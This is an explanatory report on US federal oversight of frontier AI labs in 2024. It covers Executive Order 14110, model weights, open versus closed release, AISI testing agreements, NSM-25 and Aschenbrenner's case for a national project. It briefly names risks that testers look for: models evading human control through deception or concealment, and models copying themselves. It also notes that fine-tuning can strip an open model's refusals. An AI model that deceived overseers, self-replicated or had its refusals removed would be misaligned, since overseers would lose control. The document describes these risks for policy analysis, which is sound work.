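# The US federal government and frontier AI laboratories in 2024: testing, the security of model weights and open releases

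## Frontier models, their weights and the federal powers of early 2024

In 2024 US government scientists began testing the most capable AI models, which only a few companies build, before their developers released them. Officials asked how these companies guarded the files that contain the models, defence agencies bought access to the models, and the Commerce Department considered whether to restrict developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Most of this activity drew its authority from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

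Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A model at the frontier in early 2024 could be ordinary a year later, which is a problem for any rule that defines the frontier by a number.

### What the weights are

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It calculates each prediction by multiplying and adding, using billions of stored numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights contain whatever grammar, chemistry and programming the model has learned. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official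 text of the order in the Federal Register, defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes adding safety measures at this stage too. So a model's tendency to refuse to help with a weapon is stored largely in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry, and a person who can alter the weights can train it to stop refusing.

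When training ends, the developer saves the model's weights as a set of files. Meta's largest model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

The weights file contains most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the nonprofit policy research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the training data and the engineers' refinements to the method. A rival would need all of this to reproduce the weights from scratch. Someone who copies the file needs computers to run the model and its architecture (the layout of the calculation), which an attacker might infer from the weights. RAND puts the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens, or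 less than five dollars per million tokens (about 750,000 words).

RAND also had a practical reason for concentrating on weights. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Training data often come from public websites. Weights are bulky, and few people need to read them in full, so a company has a fair chance of securing them. A later RAND report, however, ranks algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient, among the most valuable assets in the field. Stolen techniques would help a thief train future models, not just run an existing one.

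### Open and closed release

A developer with a finished model can keep the weights private or publish them. In a closed release, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a partner, and customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) gives GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples, and notes that this arrangement lets a company enforce restrictions on users and add safety filters. In an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. The training data and code may stay private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source as programmers use the term.

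In practice, open and closed models differ in how much control the developer keeps after release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares them property by property, and three of its points are relevant to government.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, because every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls. It can look, for example, for a customer who keeps asking about pathogens. Users can run a downloaded model wherever they like, and by default its developer cannot see how they use it. Some oversight remains possible when users rent the model from a specialised hosting company, because the host knows what it is running and can cooperate with the developer.

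A closed developer who finds a flaw can retrain the model or tighten a filter, and every customer gets the new version. An open developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work. Users can also strip out an open model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers who sell fine-tuning as a service face a similar problem.

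Open and closed models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. The developer of a closed model can cut off a user or retire the model, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread online even though the company had tried to limit access to approved users.

Many users want the same features that worry security officials. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a technology company, and a researcher can study the internals of a model that its maker cannot later withdraw. Models can also be partly open. In February 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, requested public comment on the subject in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a Federal Register notice that described "gradients" of openness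 and acknowledged that "wide availability" had no agreed definition.

### The laboratories

Five companies mattered most. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sold access to closed models. Google DeepMind kept its flagship Gemini models closed, while Google published the weights of a separate family, Gemma. xAI, Elon Musk's company, was the newcomer and made the Grok models. Unlike the others, Meta published the weights of its strongest language model.

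Smaller developers also released weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) lists Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI alongside Meta and Google, and notes that they did not always release their most advanced models. The government could postpone deciding how to handle open weights as long as companies withheld their best models and released only those well behind the frontier.

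Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024 made it harder for the federal government to wait, because anyone with sufficient hardware could now download a model close to the best ones offered only as a service. On MMLU, a broad examination of academic knowledge, Meta reported a score of 87.3 for its model, against 85.1 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4, 89.1 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama trailed Claude by more on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scoring 51.1 against 59.4. These are Meta's own measurements.

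### The agencies

No single regulator was in charge of AI. The Commerce Department received the largest share of the work and divided it among three of its agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, had to produce guidance on testing models. The department also placed a new AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST, and the institute became the government's main unclassified testing body. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on communications policy, took on open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule later in 2024 to set a regular schedule for the companies' reports to the government.

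The Energy Department was involved because of its staff's expertise in weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and the department employs people with the clearances to judge whether a model's answer about bomb design is actually dangerous. The order gave the department 270 days to plan tools for assessing whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, along with guardrails against them.

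Homeland Security, which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines, had 180 days to evaluate how AI might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to recommend how the government should oversee models that could pose this risk. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. Both departments also had to run pilot projects that used AI, such as language models, to find and repair flaws in government software, so they were users of the technology as well as its overseers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and code-making arm, knows more than any civilian office about how foreign states break into computer networks, and its role in overseeing AI has grown since early 2024.

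### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order covered immigration, civil rights, consumer protection and much else. The provisions that reached the frontier laboratories are in its fourth section, and they start from a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model. To qualify, a model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to show, or be easy to modify so that it showed, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such risk:

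- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing the dangerous abilities. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents was still covered if the underlying model contained the knowledge.

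A definition based on capability is awkward to apply before anyone has tested the model, so the order also set a threshold based on training computation. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one addition or multiplication). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

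Companies that were developing such models, or showed an intent to, had to report to the government on a continuing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training runs, the physical and digital security around them, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until NIST published guidance, this meant any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model copying itself. Commerce had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to put the duty into effect under the Defense Production Act, which gives the President authority over industry for national defence.

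The order's reporting provisions required only disclosure and gave Commerce no power to stop a release. The order set no safety standard that a model had to pass, so a company could report weak security and alarming test results and still comply.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' existence and location. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but real training runs take longer because chips never work at their theoretical maximum. Another provision required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

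Biden also commissioned two documents, both due within 270 days, by 26 July 2024. One was a report on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 responses to its request for comment and published the report on 30 July, recommending that the government monitor the risks for the time being. The other was a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October, three months late.

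### The threshold applied to Llama 3.1

The computation that goes into a model can be estimated from two figures, its number of parameters and the number of tokens in its training data. The rule of thumb, which the *UberWeb* (2026) paper on training data calls the standard approximation, is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, which adds four. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

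Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta gives the same figure, which is 38 per cent of the order's threshold. The largest open-weight model of 2024, which Meta described as comparable to GPT-4, therefore fell outside the interim reporting rule. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

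Its closed rivals seem to have fallen outside it too. Their developers did not publish the figures, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, has estimated them.

| Laboratory | Model | Weights in 2024 | Estimated training operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | closed | 5.0 × 10^25 | 50% |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | open | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
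| OpenAI | GPT-4o | closed | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% |
| xAI | Grok-2 | closed | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |

The figures for Llama and Grok-2 are fairly firm. Epoch AI estimated those for GPT-4o and Claude from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. An error that large would still leave both models under the threshold.

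Companies had to report plans for a training run above the threshold, but the models already on sale fell below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed the threshold of 10^26, and Epoch AI estimates Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26.

A more serious weakness of a fixed threshold is that models need less computation over time to reach the same performance. The later RAND report finds that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that pace held, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need only an eighth as many in 2025, well below the threshold. The order did direct Commerce to update the conditions regularly. The executive order on AI that Trump signed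 in 2026 uses measured ability instead. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the NSA determines which systems count as "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process.

### The two questions of 1. 2024

Unlike radar, satellite navigation and nuclear power, frontier AI did not begin with government money or direction. Washington had little experience with such an important technology that it had neither funded nor ordered. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a commentary on NSM-25 by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Vivek Chilukuri observes that the companies govern themselves and sell mostly to other private companies and foreign governments. He concludes that the government and the companies need a new model of shared governance. NSM-25 made AISI the lead for voluntary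 testing before release. It remained unsettled whether the government should keep asking the laboratories to cooperate, direct the work itself, or keep its distance.

The other dispute was whether developers may publish powerful weights at all. It affects the first, because guarding a closed model achieves less if an equally capable one is free to download, and RAND notes that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. It also leaves less room for error, because an agency that is too close to a company or too distant from it can correct this the following year, but a decision to allow the release of weights cannot be reversed.

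## The case for voluntary cooperation: the Biden administration's arrangement

The Biden administration asked the laboratories to let government scientists test new models before release, but the laboratories were free to refuse. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, defended this approach in a speech to military officers and officials at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October 2024, the day the White House published NSM-25.

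### Why the administration asked and did not order

Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, named three features that set AI apart from earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and space flight, beginning with its speed. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work, and by 2022 Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. Sullivan told his audience to imagine the same pace in their own fields and warned that a particular use of AI could look fundamentally different in six weeks.

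He had also found that the experts disagreed about how AI would progress. Some told him that capabilities would keep growing exponentially, perhaps with enormous consequences within the decade. Others thought that progress had slowed or soon would, and that most of the remaining work lay in applying existing models. Sullivan concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range. Early testing is a reasonable choice on either forecast, while a licensing system would depend much more on one of them being right. If the sceptics are right, testing takes up some scientists' time, and if they are wrong, the government learns about a dangerous model before the public can use it.

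The third feature was that private companies led the field. In NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden writes that much of the computing power and of the scientific and engineering expertise is concentrated in the private sector, and he acknowledges that the government is short of people with AI skills. Sullivan saw advantages in private leadership, because American companies had given the country a lead over its rivals and taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training. But it meant that the government's own staff could not tell the President what a new model could do, although they could do so for a new warhead.

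The government could offer the companies the judgement of weapons designers and codebreakers with access to classified information, and timely warnings about foreign spies and hackers.

The case for voluntary cooperation rests on testers' need for a company's help. To find out what an unreleased model can do, testers need the model, time with it, and advice from engineers who know how to get the most out of it. A company will supply these more willingly to a partner than to an agency that can fine it or block its product. A law that requires a company to report the results of any dangerous-capability tests it runs also gives the company a reason to run fewer of them.

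Sullivan also argued that safety work would speed up the government's own use of AI, because officials hesitate to adopt systems they do not trust. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that civil servants worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and that clear guidance reassures them. Sullivan cited the railways, where safety standards allowed trains to run faster. This is an awkward example for a voluntary scheme, since Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on interstate trains in 1893.

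### AISI and its agreements with the laboratories

After Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department set up its AI Safety Institute inside NIST, with Elizabeth Kelly as director. NIST has worked on measurement science for more than 120 years and does not license products, so a company could give NIST's scientists access without giving it to a regulator. On 26 July 2024, NIST released a first public draft of guidance on managing the risk of misuse of dual-use foundation models.

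By then sixteen companies had made general safety promises to the White House, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, but these did not go as far as the institute's later agreements, which allowed government scientists to review the models.

Before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, Anthropic let the UK AI Safety Institute test the model. The institute shared its results with the US AISI under an agreement between the two institutes. The US government therefore received test results on a frontier model two months before it announced its own agreement with Anthropic.

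On 29 August 2024, the US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each sets up a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provide for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

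The memoranda obliged the companies to do very little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. NIST announced no minimum testing period, no list of required tests and no definition of a "major" new model. It also announced no power to delay a release and no penalty for a company that stopped sharing. If AISI's scientists found that a model gave real help to someone trying to grow a pathogen, they could tell the company and propose a fix, but the company would decide whether to adopt it and when to launch.

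Both companies welcomed the agreements. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told FedScoop that the institute's expertise would strengthen the company's ability to identify and reduce risks. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that for "many reasons", which he did not list, it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. One reason may have been the AI safety bill that companies and legislators were fighting over in California that summer. A company that cooperates with federal testers can argue that the states should leave the matter to the federal government.

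The August agreements covered two of the five leading laboratories. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not sign. Meta's absence was the most serious gap, because Meta could not recall a faulty model once people had downloaded it. AISI could download and study an open model without permission once it was released, but its advice would then come too late to affect the release.

### The testing tasks in NSM-25

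NSM-25 gave AISI a clearer position in the government. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI for U.S. National Security* (2024), held the evening before the memorandum came out, a senior official called the memorandum a "formal charter" for the institute. Section 3.3 makes AISI the main point of contact for private developers on the testing of frontier models, both before and after release. A company with a new model would deal mainly with one office instead of explaining the model separately to several departments. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on the memorandum adds that the institute's staff are experts in the technology.

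Biden divided the testing among agencies according to whether it is classified. AISI leads the voluntary unclassified tests, which cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. They can also cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The NSA builds classified tests for cyberattacks, and the Energy Department handles nuclear and radiological risks. This division lets AISI's scientists discuss most of their work with company engineers who have no security clearance, while the other two agencies test models against information the engineers cannot see.

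The memorandum sets deadlines in days from 24 October 2024, which work out as follows.

| Deadline | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | NSA | Develop rapid classified tests of how far models could help cyberattackers |
| 120 days (21 February 2025) | Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | AISI | Pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
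| 180 days (22 April 2025) | AISI | Issue guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks |
| 180 days (22 April 2025) | Energy | Complete initial nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 210 days (22 May 2025) | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | Draw up a roadmap for classified tests on chemical and biological threats |
| 270 days (21 July 2025) | AISI and Energy, separately | Report to the President, then again at least once a year |

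AISI had to test whether either of the two models could help with offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions by itself, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The institute would then share its findings, and any changes the developer should make before release, with the national security adviser, the developer and, where appropriate, other agencies.

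Biden told AISI to "pursue" the tests "subject to private sector cooperation", so the institute could have complied by asking two companies to take part, even if both had refused.

The Energy Department's task was more elaborate. It had to create regularly updated automated tests and an interface through which human experts could question a model. It also had to work out how to move a company's model into a government facility quickly and securely. This raises legal and technical problems because the company is handing over its most valuable file. The department had up to 30 days to finish its initial evaluation after the National Nuclear Security Administration received a model at a suitable level of classification. Its scientists would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might make it more capable. Without the second test, they could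 mistake a model's refusal to answer for a lack of knowledge.

NSM-25 also requires every agency that conducts or funds safety tests to share the results with AISI within 30 days of completing them, subject to the rules on classified information. If the Energy Department took its full 30 days to evaluate a model and another 30 to share the results, AISI would receive them two months after the department received the model, and the laboratory might have released it by then.

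Evaluating models for chemical and biological weapons risks was to take longer, and Biden at first asked only for a roadmap for classified testing. One difficulty is that a government scientist who asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and then checks whether the answer would work, appears to be doing weapons research. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the evaluations for the development of an offensive capability.

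Under Section 3.3, if AISI or another agency found that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, AISI would also tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The section gives AISI no authority to go further. In its yearly report to the President, AISI had to summarise the assessments, say whether it had thought changes necessary and whether they had worked, and judge the adequacy of its own testing methods. This last requirement was sensible, because the science of testing models was young and a weak test could miss a danger and mislead everyone who relied on the result.

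The earliest of these deadlines fell a month after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, so his successor would have to finish the testing system Biden had designed. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026.

### The taskforce and the advisory board

On 20 November 2024 AISI announced a taskforce of government specialists, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. The Defense Department took part through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA, the Energy Department through ten of its national laboratories, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. The National Institutes of Health supplied medical and biological expertise.

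The members agreed to lend the taskforce their experts, equipment and other resources. Together they would develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-team exercises. Through the taskforce, AISI could draw on weapons scientists and laboratories that a small institute within a standards agency could not have assembled on its own. TRAINS outlasted the administration, and by May 2026, after Commerce had turned AISI into CAISI, more than ten agencies were taking part.

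The Department of Homeland Security sought advice directly from the heads of the laboratories. Executive Order 14110 had instructed the secretary of homeland security to establish an AI Safety and Security Board, with members from industry, universities and government, to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. When the department announced the board in April 2024, the members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. The board had no part in testing models. The administration wanted these executives because they understood the technology, but they also had a large financial interest in the rules the government wrote, so their advice needed to be read with that in mind.

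### Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act

The administration let companies decline to have their models tested, but it made reporting mandatory. The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

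The Act is about industrial supply, so BIS had to explain how AI test results related to defence, which it did in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. BIS reasoned that manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and security software already use AI, and that the most capable models could improve these products. The government therefore needed to know who was building such models. It also needed the companies' safety results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and details of their security, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model on which the armed forces relied. Finally, BIS argued that industry had to be ready for foreign adversaries or terrorists who might use the models. The argument is convincing for reliability and security. It is less convincing as a reason to include a company's tests on biological weapons in a study of industrial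 capacity, although BIS could answer that the government has to know about a threat before it can invest in defences.

BIS had begun its first collection on 26 January 2024, two days before the executive order's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The September proposal would have made this one-time survey a regular one. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo presented the proposal as a way for the government to keep pace with the technology, in a statement quoted in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

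A training run of more than 10^26 operations would trigger a report, as would acquiring or developing a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Both thresholds match those in the executive order. A cluster would count only if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. BIS left models trained mainly on biological sequences to a separate survey.

A company planning either activity within the next six months would have gone through the following steps:

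1. It would notify BIS by email on the next quarterly date, which could be 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. A notice sent in April would cover plans up to the middle of October.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any requests for clarification.
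4. In later quarters with nothing to report, the company would still have to confirm this to BIS, until it had done so seven times in a row.

The questions would cover the matters listed in the executive order, including who held the weights of each model and how the company protected them. A company could report, for example, that a cloud partner also held a copy. BIS said the government could use this information to work out which models were secure enough for defence products and whether it needed to act against theft. The Act forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence, so outsiders could not have checked the answers.

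The burden would have been light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. BIS also acknowledged that the training threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

A more serious weakness was that BIS would depend on each company's account of itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could also report. An engineer who thought the company had played down a worrying result could then have reported it there.

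BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies. Two months later Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The revocation removed the President's instruction to use the Defense Production Act in this way, but did not repeal the Act itself.

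### If a company refuses

The obvious objection is that a company can refuse a test, or withdraw when a test becomes inconvenient. A reporter who had been covering the fight over the California bill raised this on the White House call in October 2024. It seemed to him that the companies very much wanted to keep their safety commitments voluntary, and he asked whether the administration planned to make them firmer, so that they would not depend on "the whims of these CEOs".

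The senior official replied that the administration was still working with Congress, where members had made several proposals for regulating AI. The official added that the memorandum mainly set out the government's commitments on its own use of AI, which would also help it adopt the technology faster. The answer was weak because it didn't address what the government would do if a laboratory refused to share a model.

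A better reply is that the administration could not make testing compulsory in 2024. Commerce could demand information but could not hold back a release. Requiring approval before launch would almost certainly have needed a new law, which Congress had not passed. CSIS remarks, about power plants and data centres, that the White House can lead and persuade but has limited ability to command, and the same was true of testing. If the practical alternative to voluntary tests was no tests, the administration was right to accept voluntary ones. It could also build up the government's skill in the meantime, so that competent testers would be available if a later Congress made testing mandatory.

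The companies also had reasons to stay. They could learn from government specialists whose knowledge they could not buy, they wanted defence contracts, and a good record with AISI helped them argue against stricter laws. But these incentives are weakest when testing matters most. If a laboratory is racing a rival to release a model, and its own engineers find that the model is alarmingly good at breaking into computers, an outside test could delay the launch or produce an embarrassing finding. The company then has more reason than usual to shorten the test or skip it. The BIS rule would have been some protection in such a case, because the company would still have had to report its own red-team results if the model was above the threshold, but that protection was lost when Trump revoked the order.

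The government, like the companies, could withdraw from the arrangement. Congress had passed no law establishing AISI or requiring it to test anything, and the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI were no more binding on the government than on the laboratories. A new president could close the institute or change its purpose without asking Congress or the companies.

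## The case for a government-led national security programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought voluntary testing was far too weak for the systems he expected within a few years. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published on 4 June 2024, he predicted that the US government would join the leading laboratories in a single, closely guarded project to build the most powerful AI. He called this a forecast of what would happen whether people liked it or not, but he also called the project the only sane option, so the essays can fairly be judged as advice too. He had a financial interest in the subject because he had founded an investment firm focused on AI.

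Much of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people. Only one step in the argument describes the world of 2024, and the rest are forecasts.

| Step in the argument | Kind of claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher | forecast | 2027 |
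| Automated research leads to superintelligence | forecast | by 2030 |
| A short lead in superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage | forecast | around 2030 |
| The laboratories cannot keep out foreign spies | claim about the present | 2024 |
| Key research secrets leak to China | forecast | by June 2026 |
| The government takes charge of a national project | forecast | 2027 or 2028 |

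### Models that do AI research

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay, Aschenbrenner extrapolates from the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school pupil. He measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computation used in training with gains from better methods. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

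Aschenbrenner found that computation and efficiency were each growing by a factor of roughly 3.2 a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Over four years, each would grow a hundredfold, multiplying effective compute by 10,000. His own forecast was about 100,000, which fits if a developer builds a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more and so increases its computation a thousandfold. He expected further gains from giving models tools and letting them work through long tasks as agents. A company whose models could do AI research could run millions of them, and he thought they might make a decade's progress in a year.

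Aschenbrenner acknowledged that developers were running out of text. He estimated that a large archive of the web held about 30 trillion tokens without duplicates, only about twice what Meta had used for Llama 3. Training on the same text again helps only up to a point. He expected the laboratories to get past this limit with synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. He based this partly on the optimism of people in the industry, who had an interest in sounding confident.

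Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the essays' claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. One such assumption is that growth in effective compute will produce models that can do people's jobs. The trend lines measure the inputs to training, and exam scores measure some of the resulting abilities, but neither directly shows that a model can choose a research question and pursue it for months.

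### A decisive military advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to support the military step of his argument. He noted that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, he argued, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

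Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner also had to argue that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, for example by finding submarines, sabotaging missiles with tiny drones and building vast numbers of interceptors. This is the most speculative part of his case. A country would have to invent such weapons, then build and deploy them before its rival reacted.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* connects this idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an advantage large enough for complete world domination. AI could be very useful to an army without providing an advantage close to that size. A smaller advantage would justify defence contracts and research funding but would be a poor reason to merge the country's leading laboratories.

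Aschenbrenner rated China's best models as comparable, at most, to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he thought China could catch up by making its own chips, stealing research and building power stations faster than the United States. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

He also wanted a lead for safety reasons. A country two years ahead could stop for six months if its engineers became unsure whether they could control a new system, but it would probably keep going if its lead were only two months. He doubted that a treaty could allow for such a pause, because either side could gain so much by breaking it.

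### The laboratories' security in 2024

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner claims that thousands of people at the laboratories had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He says Google DeepMind perhaps had the best security, but notes that it rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

He was less worried about the weights of existing models than about research methods. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would not help China much, he wrote, but the laboratories were already working out the methods that would lead to AGI. Weights would matter more later, but securing them well would take years because it would require new hardware and differently designed data centres.

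Aschenbrenner wanted data centres with no outside network connection, guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for classified material. The NSA or a similar agency would regularly try to break in. He argued that only the government could vet staff so intrusively, or threaten people with prison for leaking.

Aschenbrenner answered the objection that such measures would slow research by arguing that the country would do better at 90 per cent of its current pace with a lead it could keep than at full speed with no secrets. A single company might still refuse, because it would be delayed while its competitors were not. His argument is sound if the measures work, but it is doubtful that they would work for research methods. He thought that only dozens of people at a laboratory needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, but the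 later RAND report on algorithmic insights finds that these insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights.

His case is stronger on the security of model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's earlier finding that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But the government could assist a company without taking control of it. The NSA could test the company's defences and the FBI could vet its staff while the company kept running its own research.

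### How the project would work

Aschenbrenner argues in *IV. The Project* that the government should do more than assist the laboratories, because no chief executive should have sole command of something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government. In his view, the laboratories' own arrangements have a much worse record and failed at their first test. This apparently refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within days.

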